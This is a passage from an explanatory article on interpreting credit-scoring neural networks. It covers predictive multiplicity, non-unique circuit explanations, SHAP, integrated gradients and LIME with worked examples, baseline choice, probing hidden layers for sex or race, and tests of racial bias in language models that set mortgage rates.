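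All of this evidence comes from toy models, and Elhage and colleagues write that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Later work on language models often starts from superposition without testing it. For example, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) presents it as one of two hypotheses behind its method for extracting features from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Superposition is hard to test directly in a trained credit network because nobody has a list of the network's features, whereas the toy-model researchers made up the features themselves and so knew what to look for.

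Claiming that a small credit network uses superposition therefore means assuming that the toy results carry over, and the conditions behind them fit some lending networks better than others. A network with 20 inputs and 50 hidden units does not obviously lack dimensions, and inputs such as income and utilisation are above zero for nearly everyone. Rare flags, hundreds of occupation codes or thousands of merchants are much closer to the artificial data. Finding a unit with mixed responses would not prove superposition either. Cui and colleagues cite earlier work in which polysemantic units arose as a side effect of training, although the network had more dimensions than it needed. In the example network, h2 mixes utilisation with short history because adding the two helps to predict default, even though its layer stores nothing in superposition.

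### Equally accurate models, different refusals

Training normally starts from random constants, and networks that start from different ones usually differ slightly in their scores as well as internally. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) uses the term "predictive multiplicity" for cases in which models perform almost equally well but give conflicting predictions, and it names lending as a field where this affects people. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, explain that this is hard to avoid because, as long as a model makes some errors, another model can make the same number of errors about different people. Two models that each misjudge 180 of the same 1,000 applicants could in principle disagree about 360 of them.

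Black and colleagues measured how often this happens on two public credit datasets. For each dataset, they trained 500 networks that differed only in their random starting constants. They drew 24 at random, compared every pair's decisions for every test applicant, and repeated this ten times. They did the same with networks that differed only in which single record was missing from the training data. For each applicant, they also listed the five inputs where a small change most affected a network's score, and counted how many of those inputs two networks shared.

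| | German Credit | Taiwanese Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants on whom 24 networks were not unanimous (different starting constants) | 57% | 8.2% |
| The same, with one training record removed | 26% | 3.1% |
| Top-five inputs in common: same applicant, two networks | 1.4 of 5 | 3.8 of 5 |
| Top-five inputs in common: two applicants, same network | 1.0 of 5 | 2.8 of 5 |

The 57% comes from German Credit, a tiny dataset with 800 records in this experiment, and no lender should train a network on so few. The measure is also strict, because an applicant counts even if only one of the 24 networks gives a different decision from the rest. In that case, only 23 of the 276 pairs of networks disagree, or about 8%. The Taiwanese figure is probably a better guide for a lender with plenty of data, and even there roughly one applicant in twelve could have had a different decision only because of the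 random numbers at the start of training. A lender cannot assume that these are all borderline cases, since Black and colleagues cite earlier findings that a network's confidence in a prediction may not track how consistent that prediction is across retrainings.

The inputs behind the decisions varied more than the decisions did. On German Credit, two networks' lists of top inputs for the same applicant had barely more in common than one network's lists for two different applicants. This may be partly due to the method, which relies on the score's response to tiny changes and so picks up any local roughness. However, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, used four attribution methods and also found that networks could reach the same prediction from different inputs. They trained pools of 100 networks on tables of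 numbers representing spoken letters, handwritten digits and waveforms, not on credit data. Varying the starting constants generally produced less agreement about the top inputs than varying the order of the training data or varying dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training. They add that such attributions don't reveal a network's internal mechanism.

In *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?*, Cavus (2026) trained up to 20 models on each of nine public datasets, using model families that included boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. Between 45% and 100% of the models came within 5% of the best model's AUC, and they disagreed more about people with the rarer outcome, which in most of these datasets is the bad one. A 5% margin is generous for credit, though. By that standard, logistic regression, with an average AUC of 0.715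 in Baesens and colleagues' benchmark, would count as equal to CatBoost, with 0.750. One of the nine datasets, on bank marketing, records whether customers took up a deposit, not whether they defaulted.

This variation makes the advice that comes with a refusal less reliable. In the earlier example, A would have passed with missed payments at 0.2 instead of 0.6. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review, reports that such "what if" results from one model often don't hold for another that is equally good. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues, 2024) notes that each update to a model introduces new arbitrary choices. A could therefore do what the lender suggested and still be refused by next year's network. The reasons in the original notice would still have been accurate for the model that made the decision, which is all that US law requires of them.

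Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that the EU's AI Act gives developers a reason to report how far comparable models disagree about an individual, because its documentation duties mention accuracy "for specific persons". They suggest that lenders and other users should see this information, so that a person can review the cases where the models disagree. The Act never mentions disagreement between models, so this is their interpretation, and the standards that would put the accuracy duties into practice were unfinished when they made it.

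Black and colleagues' technical remedy is to let many networks vote and to withhold a decision when the majority is not clear enough. With 20 networks in each group, no two groups gave conflicting decisions on either credit dataset, and the groups withheld a decision on 16.5% of German and 2.3% of Taiwanese applicants. Voting also made the lists of influential inputs more consistent, but it does not help a validator who wants to interpret a hidden layer, because each of the 20 networks has its own hidden layers.

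### One network, many explanations

A bank could try to avoid these problems by permanently fixing one network and studying only that. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the procedure a trained network follows. Researchers usually look for a circuit, a subset of units and connections that reproduces a given behaviour on its own, and then state what each part does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether such an explanation is unique, using networks small enough to check nearly every candidate.

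One example is a network that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Such a network might flag a joint loan application when exactly one partner has defaulted before. One procedure checks that at least one partner has defaulted, then that they haven't both defaulted. Another checks whether only the first partner has defaulted and whether only the second has, and flags the application if either is true. The two procedures always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps, so it is reasonable to ask which one a given network carries out.

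The network had two hidden layers of three units each. Méloux and colleagues removed parts of it in every possible way and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label each unit in a circuit with a logical step, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations. Each circuit averaged about 536 valid sets of labels, which makes more than 45,000 explanations for one network. They also took two candidate procedures and, for each, searched for groups of units whose values changed as they should under that procedure when the researchers altered them. They found perfect matches for both procedures, with a total of 159 different ways of placing them in the network.

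As the width of the hidden layers increased from two units to five, the median number of circuit explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one explanation. Networks that had to learn several logical functions at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity, but the decline levelled off after four functions.

In these counts, two circuits are different even if they differ by a single connection, so many of the 910,000 may be near-duplicates. But the XOR result doesn't depend on near-duplicates, because it includes two procedures with different steps. Méloux and colleagues themselves raise the more serious doubt of how much we can learn about larger networks from toy networks on toy tasks. They did, however, find 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

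Later research on this question in language models has had mixed results. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found structurally different circuits that performed the same function in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. If that is typical, it hardly matters which circuit an analyst finds. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which considers explanations that must be put on file, found that different defensible choices in the analysis produced different circuits, and that these were not interchangeable in function. In that case, the explanation a bank files would reflect its analyst's choices as well as its model.

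*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that alternative groups of units were more common when a language model was unsure of its answer than when it was confident. If credit networks behave the same way, which would need testing, explanations of their decisions would be least settled for applicants near the cut-off, who have the most reason to want an explanation.

Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic view that an explanation need not be unique, as long as it predicts what the model will do and how to change it. Such an explanation would help a validator who wants to know where the model will fail. It would be less helpful to a validator who wants to know whether the network infers an applicant's sex when computing a score, because one valid explanation might include that step and another might not.

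### Signs that networks converge

There is also evidence that separately trained networks have much in common. Elhage and colleagues cite several studies that found units in different networks that respond to the same properties. Their clearest example is the curve detector, a unit that responds to curved edges and reliably appears in sufficiently sophisticated image networks.

The Taiwanese credit results suggest the same thing, at least for outputs. Each network was wrong about roughly 18% of applicants, but the 24 networks disagreed on only 8.2%. So all 24 made the same mistake on at least 9.8% of applicants, which is more than half of each network's errors. These shared errors are limited evidence about hidden layers, because some borrowers default without warning, and any sensible model would get them wrong however it worked inside.

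Networks can also converge on the same features even if their individual units have no fixed meaning. In the rewritten example network, no single unit equals h1, but g1 + g2 − 1 does, for every applicant. For A that sum is 1.5 + 0 − 1 = 0.5, and for B it is 0.9 + 0.1 − 1 = 0. Someone comparing the two networks unit by unit would wrongly conclude that the original's main risk signal had vanished, but comparing directions would show that it is intact. If networks trained on loan data do converge, they probably share directions rather than individual units. How closely they match may depend on the data, since curves appear in almost every photograph, but a few hundred loan records can support many different explanations of who defaults.

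## Explaining a decision through its inputs

A lender can find out which inputs moved an applicant's score, without interpreting any hidden unit, by changing figures on the application, running the network again and comparing the scores. An attribution divides one applicant's score among the inputs, and the lender can turn the largest shares into reason codes. Shapley values and integrated gradients calculate these shares from the network itself. LIME and proxy models replace the network with a simpler model and explain that one.

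### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among the players who earned it together. For a credit score, the players are the inputs, and the payoff is the difference between the applicant's score and the score of a baseline, which is a reference applicant or population. The best-known software for calculating Shapley values is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations).

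Applicant A has *u* = 0.9, *m* = 0.6 and *a* = 0.4, and the example network gives A a score *z* of 1.6. The baseline is an applicant with *u* = 0.3, *m* = 0 and *a* = 0.2, who scores −2. The method divides the gap of 3.6 among the three inputs by starting from the baseline's figures, switching them to A's one at a time, and measuring how much each switch adds to *z*. These amounts depend on the order of switching, so the method averages them over all six orders.

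| Order of switching | Utilisation | Missed payments | Short history |
|---|---|---|---|
| *u*, *m*, *a* | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| *u*, *a*, *m* | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| *a*, *u*, *m* | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| *m*, *u*, *a* | 3.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| *m*, *a*, *u* | 3.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| *a*, *m*, *u* | 3.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

The general formula for input *j* is

φ(*j*) = Σ [ |S|! (*n* − |S| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(S with *j*) − *v*(S) ]

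Here *n* is the number of inputs, S is a set of inputs that leaves out *j*, and |S| is its size. *v*(S) is the score when the inputs in S have the applicant's figures and the rest have the baseline's. The sum runs over every possible S, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before *j*. If the baseline is a population, *v*(S) is the average score when each member in turn supplies the remaining figures.

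Three inputs require only eight scores, but 20 inputs require about a million. For a model with hundreds of inputs, the software has to estimate the values from a sample of combinations or use a shortcut designed for that type of model.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients changes all the inputs together, moving in a straight line from the baseline to the applicant. Along the way it measures how steeply the score rises with each input. It then multiplies an input's average slope by the total change in that input:

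IG(*j*) = (*x*ⱼ − *b*ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*/∂*x*ⱼ evaluated at *b* + *t*(*x* − *b*) d*t*

In this formula, *f* is the network's score, *x* is the applicant, *b* is the baseline, and *t* runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the applicant.

Along the path from the baseline to A, *h2* is always above zero, but *h1* stays at zero for the first 7/12, until *u* and *m* together exceed 1. The slope for utilisation is therefore 2 at first and 6 for the last 5/12, an average of 3.67. Multiplying this by the change in utilisation, 0.6, gives 2.2. The same calculation for missed payments, where the slope is 0 and then 4, gives 1.0. For short history, it is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4.

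These match the Shapley values because utilisation and missed payments each change by 0.6. If the baseline had *m* = 0.1 instead of 0, the Shapley values would stay the same, but integrated gradients would give 2.29, 0.91 and 0.4. For a large network, software approximates the integral in steps. *Towards Explainable Deep Learning for Credit Lending* (Modarres, Louie and colleagues, 2018) cites a finding that 20 to 300 steps bring the result within 5%.

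### LIME and proxy models

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) uses a linear model to approximate how the network scores applications similar to a single applicant's. It makes many slightly altered copies of the application, scores them with the network, and fits the linear model to their scores, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients serve as the explanation.

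Near A, the example network's score is exactly −7 + 6*u* + 4*m* + 2*a*, so LIME should recover weights of 6, 4 and 2. For B, the weights depend on how far the copies are from the original. B's utilisation and missed payments add up to 0.9, so LIME gives missed payments a weight of zero if this sum stays below 1 in every copy, and a positive weight if it exceeds 1 in some copies.

A proxy model approximates the network for all applicants at once. It is often a logistic regression, whose coefficients a lender can read directly. But an additive proxy, like a scorecard, cannot reproduce the example network. For the four applicants in the first section's table, the additive model with the smallest squared error gives B a score of 0.1, while the network gives B −0.4. The cut-off is 0, so this proxy would give reasons for refusing B, whom the lender approved.

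McBurnett, Turner and colleagues tested a proxy on US credit files in *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability*. They work for Equifax, a credit bureau that sells a constrained neural network as an alternative to proxies. Their network used 30 inputs to predict whether someone would fall 120 days behind on a loan within two years, and their proxy was a logistic regression with the same inputs. They ranked each person's inputs by how many points each one lost compared with its best possible value, and used the top four as reason codes.

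The proxy gave scores ranging from 348 to 563 to people whom the network scored at 400, and the two models' reason codes differed for 95% of consumers. For one person, the network's main reason was the number of debts in collection, while the proxy's was card utilisation, which was not among the network's top four reasons. For another person, the two models' lists of reasons had nothing in common.

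The 95% figure probably overstates the problem. Two lists with the same four reasons in a different order count as a mismatch, and McBurnett and colleagues describe the figure in one place as a share of consumers and in another as a share of reason codes. They also seem to have fitted the proxy to loan outcomes instead of the network's scores, and a proxy trained to imitate the network would probably match it more often. Even so, a completely different list is hard to reconcile with the US requirement that reasons reflect the factors actually scored.

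### The choice of baseline

A's principal reason changes with the baseline, even though the network and the application stay the same.

| Baseline | Baseline's score *z* | Utilisation | Missed payments | Short history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *u* = 0.3, *m* = 0, *a* = 0.2 | −2.0 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Safest possible figures, all zero | −2.0 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Applicant B | −0.4 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
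| An approved applicant with *u* = 0.8, *m* = 0.2, *a* = 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 1.6 | −0.2 |

In the last row, short history gets a negative value because A's history is longer than B's, which counts in A's favour. When the baseline is a population, the result depends on who is in it. If half its members are like the first baseline and half are like B, the values are 1.1, 1.5 and 0.2, and missed payments have the largest value.

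McBurnett and colleagues argue for a baseline with the best possible score. When a score of 600 is measured from an average of 675, some inputs raise it and others lower it, which makes the refusal hard to explain. When it is measured from a maximum of 850, every input in a suitably constrained model either lowers the score or leaves it unchanged. But both methods that the CFPB describes use averages, and a lender that measures from the maximum would have to show that its results are substantially similar. For A they might not be, since utilisation ranks first against the safest possible baseline, while missed payments rank first against the approved applicant in the last row.

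Modarres and colleagues, most of them at the bank Capital One, found the same sensitivity in a small network trained on FICO's public data on home-equity credit lines. When they chose baselines at random, changing the baseline could alter an explanation as much as changing the applicant. The explanations varied less when every baseline lay on the boundary between approval and refusal, and even less when they used only the ten of these most similar to the applicant.

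A baseline that sounds neutral may not be neutral. One network gave the average applicant a 59% risk of a bad outcome, and someone with no credit history a risk of almost 100%. Almost any refused applicant looks safe compared with the person with no history, so attributions measured from that baseline would explain why the applicant's predicted risk was lower than that person's, not why the lender refused them.

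### Conditions that attributions hide

The Shapley calculation uses only the network's scores, so any two networks with equal outputs have equal Shapley values. Integrated gradients has the same property, which Modarres and colleagues list among the principles behind the method. A's values are therefore 2.2, 1.0 and 0.4 in both the example network and the rewritten version with three hidden units. This suits reason codes, which should not change when a modeller reorders the units. But it also means that a validator cannot learn from these values what any hidden unit measures.

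The values also don't show that the effect of missed payments depends on utilisation. When both are high, they add 2.0 through *h1*, but if only one is high, *h1* adds nothing. The Shapley formula splits the 2.0 equally, so missed payments get 1.0, which would disappear if utilisation were low.

FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) gives a more realistic case, in which late mortgage payments indicate much more risk when the mortgage is large. A lender can measure such a joint effect from the scores alone if it knows which pair to test, but a model with 652 inputs has more than 212,000 pairs. FinRegLab also warns that an applicant who is told about the combination might pay down the mortgage and miss payments on other loans.

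Two models can even give A the same score and the same attributions but respond differently when A's circumstances change. Consider the scorecard

score = −2 + 3.67(*u* − 0.3) + 1.67*m* + 2(*a* − 0.2)

Like the network, the scorecard gives A a score of 1.6 and the first baseline −2, with Shapley values for A of 2.2, 1.0 and 0.4. If A's missed payments fall to zero, the scorecard's score drops to 0.6 and the lender still refuses the loan, but the network's score drops to −0.4 and the lender approves it.

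Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, with any attribution method that is complete and linear, no one can be sure of doing better than random guessing about whether raising an input would raise the score, or whether the score responds to that input at all. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline's average score. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the attribution the method would give it for its own function alone. Shapley values and integrated gradients meet both conditions.

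The theorem assumes that the model could be almost any function made of straight pieces, which is true of ReLU networks of reasonable size but not of linear models. It also assumes that the baseline includes values well away from the applicant's own, and that the user looks only at the attributions. It concerns a method's worst result across all the models that might be in use. A method may do better than that on a lender's network, although Bilodeau and colleagues report failures on eight standard tabular and image datasets. A lender that constrains its model so that the score rises with missed payments knows the direction of that effect without any attribution.

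To find out what would happen if an input changed, they recommend running the model many times with different figures, as the example lender did for A. The theorem matters less for US notices, which don't guarantee that changing a factor would lead to approval.

### Tests on credit data

In an early test, Modarres and colleagues treated the inputs with the seven largest weights in a logistic regression as the correct answer. They compared these with the inputs that each attribution method most often ranked highly in their network. Integrated gradients matched all seven. DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a baseline back through the layers, matched six, and LIME matched two. This is weak evidence about accuracy, because a network can legitimately use inputs differently from a logistic regression. As they acknowledge, a mismatch could come from the network or from an error in the attribution.

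Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, ran a much larger test for FinRegLab with researchers from Stanford. They trained models on credit bureau records of people who had applied for a credit card in 2011 and 2012. The logistic regression and a small neural network used 44 inputs, while a larger network and boosted trees used 652. Five companies and the research team then applied nine versions of SHAP and LIME to 3,000 rejected applicants, using each version to identify four inputs behind each rejection.

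No one knew the true reasons for the model's rejections, so the researchers used two indirect tests. First, they found other applicants with nearly the same values on the four inputs a tool had named, and checked whether the model approved them. If it did, something else must have mattered to the original rejection. Second, they improved the values of those four inputs and measured the change in the predicted probability of default. They also counted how many of the named inputs two tools had in common.

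| | SHAP, inputs that most raised risk | LIME | Four random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar applicants approved, complex models | 4% | 28% | 33% |
| Similar applicants approved, logistic regression | 9% | 18% | 27% |
| Rejected applicants approved after improving the four inputs, complex models | 13% | 3% | 2% |
| Inputs two tools had in common, complex models | 1.79 of 4 | 0.31 of 4 | – |
| The same, after sorting inputs into 14 categories | 2.25 of 4 | 1.51 of 4 | – |

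The table pools the results for the complex models (the boosted trees and the larger network), so it doesn't show how well the tools explained the network alone.

SHAP did best when the tool picked the inputs that most raised the applicant's risk. Versions that picked the largest values regardless of sign did worse, and they can list a factor in the applicant's favour as a reason for refusal. Two of the three LIME versions also ignored the sign, which may partly explain LIME's poor results on complex models.

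The 4% result is encouraging but doesn't prove that SHAP found the inputs the model used. An input the model ignores could pass the same test if it is closely correlated with one the model relies on. The other test guards against this, because changing an ignored input has no effect. In that test, the best SHAP versions beat both random inputs and the inputs most correlated with the ones they selected. But the effects were small, and most applicants would still have been rejected.

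Applying the same SHAP tool to different models often produced different reasons. The boosted trees and the larger network shared 30% of their named inputs. The logistic regression and the small network shared only 7%, although both used the same 44 inputs. Blattner and colleagues point out that models that have learned different patterns should have different explanations, so the disagreement need not be a fault.

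The tools were worse at finding realistic changes that would get an applicant approved within a year. For the logistic regression, they proposed an average of eight changes per applicant, which would have led to approval for 80% of applicants. For the larger network, they proposed an average of 137 changes, which would have led to approval for 27%. More than 40% of the changes proposed for the network were larger than any in a year of real data. Many applicants were far from the cut-off, which makes the task harder for any tool.

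These were research models, less refined than a lender's own. The credit bureau also required the researchers to hide some input names, so they couldn't test how lenders turn the named inputs into reason codes.

### Correlated inputs

Suppose a lender's data includes utilisation on the latest statement and average utilisation over three months, and the two figures are equal for every past applicant. One training run might produce a network that adds four times the latest figure to the score, and another might produce one that adds four times the average. The two networks would score every past applicant identically. For an applicant with both figures at 0.9, compared with a baseline of 0.3, the first network's attribution is 2.4 for the latest statement and zero for the average, and the second network's is the reverse.

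This is consistent with the rule that equal outputs give equal attributions. The networks would give different scores to someone whose two figures differed, and the Shapley calculation creates such people by switching one input at a time. A variant called conditional SHAP avoids these unlikely combinations by filling in the remaining inputs with values typical of similar people. But it can assign part of the score to an input the network doesn't use, because that input predicts one it does use. Such an input would be a poor choice for a US notice.

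*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) argues that no ranking of correlated inputs can at once match each model, stay the same when the model is retrained, and put every input in order. Its survey of 77 public datasets found unstable rankings in 68% of them. In its illustration from lending, income and debt-to-income ratio swap first place in about half of retrainings.

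The results of this preprint by independent researchers bear only indirectly on reason codes. It ranks inputs by their importance across all applicants, while a notice explains one refusal. If two inputs near the top swap places, a notice with four reasons may still list both. The preprint also misdescribes Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as showing that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, although Shapley values have both.

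They propose averaging the attributions of at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie where the data cannot separate two inputs. They calculate that this reduces reversals to under 1%. However, the average describes 25 models, and only one of them refused the applicant. A lender could solve this by also basing its decisions on the average of the 25 scores, because the Shapley values of an average score are the averages of the models' Shapley values.

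Grouping correlated inputs is simpler. In the utilisation example, a single reason code for card utilisation gets 2.4 in both networks. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attribution to single inputs can fail for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and gives a positive result for attribution to groups. Many lenders already group inputs when they write reason codes, but they need to add up the values in each group before ranking the groups. If three measures of late payment get 0.5 each and utilisation gets 0.9, utilisation is the largest single input, but late payment is the larger reason, at 1.5.

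Correlated inputs can also distort the network itself. McBurnett and colleagues show an ordinary network in which a larger past-due amount improved the applicant's score, and they blame correlation between inputs. Even an accurate attribution for that network would produce a reason that makes no sense to the applicant, so a better attribution method would not help.

Little research has examined how stable explanations are for credit networks. In *Unlocking the Black Box*, Ye and Chen (2025) applied SHAP and LIME to a neural network trained on loans from the online lender Prosper. They claim that complex models can be as explainable as simpler ones and include consistency among their criteria, but they did not measure how stable the explanations were.

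### Fixing the baseline and testing the procedure

A lender can answer much of this criticism by choosing one baseline and one procedure and using them for every applicant. For example, it could compare each refused applicant with the same group of people who only just passed, add up the values within each reason code, and list the codes that most raised the applicant's risk. If the software samples combinations of inputs, the lender can fix the random seed so that the same application to the same network always produces the same reasons. In the US, the CFPB accepts two different comparisons even for a scorecard, so it is not a decisive objection that another baseline would give different reasons.

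Consistency is not enough, since a tool that ignores the sign of SHAP values would consistently give some applicants the wrong reasons. The lender also has to test the procedure, and the checks Blattner and colleagues used are a reasonable start. It can improve the named inputs, rerun the network, and see whether the predicted risk falls more than it does when random or correlated inputs are improved. It can also sample more combinations and check whether the listed reasons change. A procedure that passes these tests on one network may fail on the next, so the lender should repeat them each time it retrains.

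## Testing what a hidden layer contains and what it uses

Attributions divide a score among a network's inputs, so they don't show whether the network has inferred an applicant's sex from those inputs. A validator can test whether a hidden layer contains such information by training a probe, a simple model that predicts a chosen property from the layer's activations. To find out whether the score depends on that information, the validator has to change the layer and measure how the score changes.

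### Training a probe

The validator first freezes the network, so that its constants no longer change. They run a set of applicants through it and record each applicant's activations at one layer, along with the property of interest, such as sex. They then fit a classifier that predicts the property from the activations, and test it on applicants it has not seen. A linear probe is a logistic regression:

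probability of the property = 1/(1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* has one weight for each hidden unit, and *w*·*h* is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. The weights define a direction in the layer, and the probe measures how far along that direction each applicant's activations lie.

In the rewritten version of the example network, which has hidden units g1, g2 and h2, a probe can test whether an applicant has missed payments. A probe with *w*·*h* + *b* = 10g1 − 10h2 − 4 gives a 0.95 probability of missed payments for A and for the low-utilisation applicant with missed payments. It gives 0.05 for the two applicants who have missed none, so it is right about all four.

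This perfect result is misleading. g1 equals *u* + *m*, and h2 equals *u* + *a* − 0.5, so g1 − h2 equals *m* − *a* + 0.5. All four applicants have the same length of history, so only *m* varies. The network never subtracts h2 from g1, so the probe computes the property itself. The probe fails for an applicant who matches A but has the shortest possible history, *a* = 1. This applicant gets 0.05 despite the missed payments. Testing on new applicants would catch the error only if their histories varied in length.

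To judge how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the layer, the validator can compare it with a guess that ignores the activations. If 80% of applicants are under 60, always answering "under 60" is right 80% of the time. The validator can also test the probe on an invented property, for example by tossing a coin for each occupation code and assigning the result to every applicant with that code. The network had no reason to learn this property, so a probe that predicts it well for new applicants is probably flexible enough to learn almost any labels. A probe's result is more convincing if it does much better on the real property than on the invented one.

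The validator should also probe the inputs and an untrained copy of the network. A hidden layer can't contain more information about an applicant's sex than the inputs do, but it can make that information easier for a linear probe to read. Even a layer with random weights can do this. Suppose a probe for sex has an AUC of 0.78 on the trained layer and 0.77 on the same layer before training. Training then added almost nothing to the probe's performance, and the result mainly reflects what the inputs reveal.

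### Readable information that doesn't affect the score

In the rewritten network, a probe can easily tell the two low-utilisation applicants apart, although their scores are equal. Missed payments raise g1 by 0.6 and lower g2 by 0.6. The two units have the same weight in the score, so the changes cancel out.

*Neural Networks and Denotation* (2021) overlooks this possibility. It describes a hypothetical lender that removes race and gender from its loan applications, then trains a probe, called an "observer model", to predict them from the network's activations. The paper concludes that if the observer performs well, the network has learned to discriminate by proxy. But good performance shows only that the information is readable. The observer may also perform poorly when the information is present, since a layer can store it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

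### Changing the layer and measuring the score

One causal test adds a direction to an applicant's activations and runs the rest of the network as usual:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

The direction *v* is often the average difference between the activations of two groups, and α sets how much of it is added. In the original example network, the difference between A and B is (0.5, 0), which comes entirely from missed payments. Adding it to B's activations, (0, 0.8), turns them into A's and raises the score from −0.4 to 1.6, so the score depends on this direction. In the rewritten network, adding (0.6, −0.6, 0) to the activations of the low-utilisation applicant with no missed payments leaves the score at −1.6, so the test correctly shows that the score does not depend on this difference.

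The size of the effect can still mislead. Adding (0.5, 0) to the same applicant's activations in the original network raises the score from −1.6 to 0.4, which would turn an approval into a refusal. But real missed payments would not change this applicant's score, because utilisation is low. Adding a direction shows that it can affect the later calculations, but the network itself might never produce that change in this applicant's activations.

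Another test removes a direction. If *w* has length 1, the formula is

*h*′ = *h* − (*w*·*h*)*w*

Every applicant then has a value of zero along *w*, so a probe that uses this direction can no longer tell them apart. If the scores change, the network may have been using the property. But the removal may also have damaged something correlated with it. Suppose women in the training data have lower incomes on average. A probe for sex will get some of its accuracy from income, so its direction will overlap with the one for income.

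For example, let the income direction be (1, 0) and the probe's direction for sex be (0.6, 0.8). An applicant whose activations reflect only a high income is at (1, 0). Removing the sex direction moves those activations to (0.64, −0.48), so the income reading falls from 1 to 0.64. If the network multiplies that reading by −2, because income lowers risk, the applicant's risk score rises by 0.72 even if the network never used sex.

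A validator can reduce this problem by fitting the probe to men and women with similar incomes, and by checking whether removing random directions changes the scores as much as removing the probe's direction does. They should also train a new probe after the removal, because other directions may still encode the applicant's sex. If the new probe can still predict sex, unchanged scores don't prove that the network ignored it.

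### Race, sex and age in credit data

US lenders may not base decisions on race or sex, and may use age only within narrow limits, but removing these fields from the data doesn't remove the information. *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (2026) reconstructed gender from other fields in credit data. Age was the strongest signal, followed by marital status. The two most influential predictors in credit scoring, the credit limit and a bill amount, also contained information about gender. Vilarino and Vicente (2020), in *An experiment on the mechanisms of racial bias in ML-based credit scoring*, found that location introduced racial bias into an experimental credit score in Brazil. They had no record of applicants' race, so they used census data.

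These findings weaken the case for testing only the characteristics a lender uses as inputs. *Algorithmic decision making methods for fair credit scoring* (2022) tested for age bias but considered it inappropriate to treat gender as a protected attribute, because laws already forbid lenders to use it. If other inputs reveal gender, it may still influence lending decisions despite such a ban.

This evidence concerns only inputs, however, because Vilarino and Vicente's model consisted of boosted trees, which have no hidden layers to probe. If the inputs reveal sex, a network's early layers probably do too, but this doesn't show whether the score uses sex beyond what income and balances legitimately indicate about risk. An approval gap doesn't show this either. *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions* (2024), which uses US mortgage applications, distinguishes gaps that come from bias in the training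 data from gaps that come from differences in the predictive inputs.

A lender could try to remove the information during training. In adversarial training, a second network tries to predict the protected characteristic from the first network's output or hidden layer. The lender trains the first network to minimise

error in predicting default − λ × the second network's error

A larger λ puts more weight on hiding the characteristic. If women have lower incomes and income predicts default, the network may have to rely less on income in order to hide sex, which would make its predictions of default less accurate.

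US lenders also face a legal obstacle. A 2021 review, *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning*, says methods using protected characteristics during training or scoring are unlikely to be acceptable, even when the lender's aim is fairer decisions. Removing a direction found with applicants' race or sex would probably raise the same objection, because that information would help shape the deployed model. The review recommends searching through different inputs and model settings for a model that narrows approval gaps while keeping its accuracy. This search doesn't require interpreting a hidden layer. In the review's example, several such models keep their performance and have less disparate impact.

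Even a probe that leaves the network unchanged must be trained on applicants for whom the characteristic is known. The review notes that US lenders may not collect race and ethnicity, except for mortgages. A card issuer could estimate race from surnames and addresses, but a probe trained on those estimates might detect the address instead of race.

### Loan decisions by language models

Language models allow a more direct test, because a researcher can change a name or a stated race in the text and keep the rest of the application the same. Lenders don't normally use these models to decide applications. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, note that language models typically perform worse than established methods on tables of credit data, although lenders might combine the two to make use of text.

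Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, asked five open models from 2024 to set mortgage rates for 197 simulated applicants. Each applicant appeared once as white and once as Black, with the same finances. Each model's average rate was 5 to 32 basis points higher for the Black version (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). They compare this with a gap of about 6.5 basis points in actual US lending, after similar controls. When the models received only a credit score and race, the average gap ranged from 59 basis points more for the Black version to 97 less, so the direction of the bias depended on the model.

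The gap generally shrank when a university replaced race. The two universities were Howard, which is historically Black, and Brigham Young, where less than 1% of students are Black. When given full financial details, the models charged the Howard version between 1 and 16 basis points more. This is an imperfect test of race because nearly all of Brigham Young's students belong to the same church, so a model could respond to religion instead.

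Newer models gave different results. Tripathy and Buckmann tested Google's Gemma 3 12B on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. It approved 27.27% of applications with typically White names and 27.13% of those with typically Black names. It gave the two applications different decisions in only 22 pairs.

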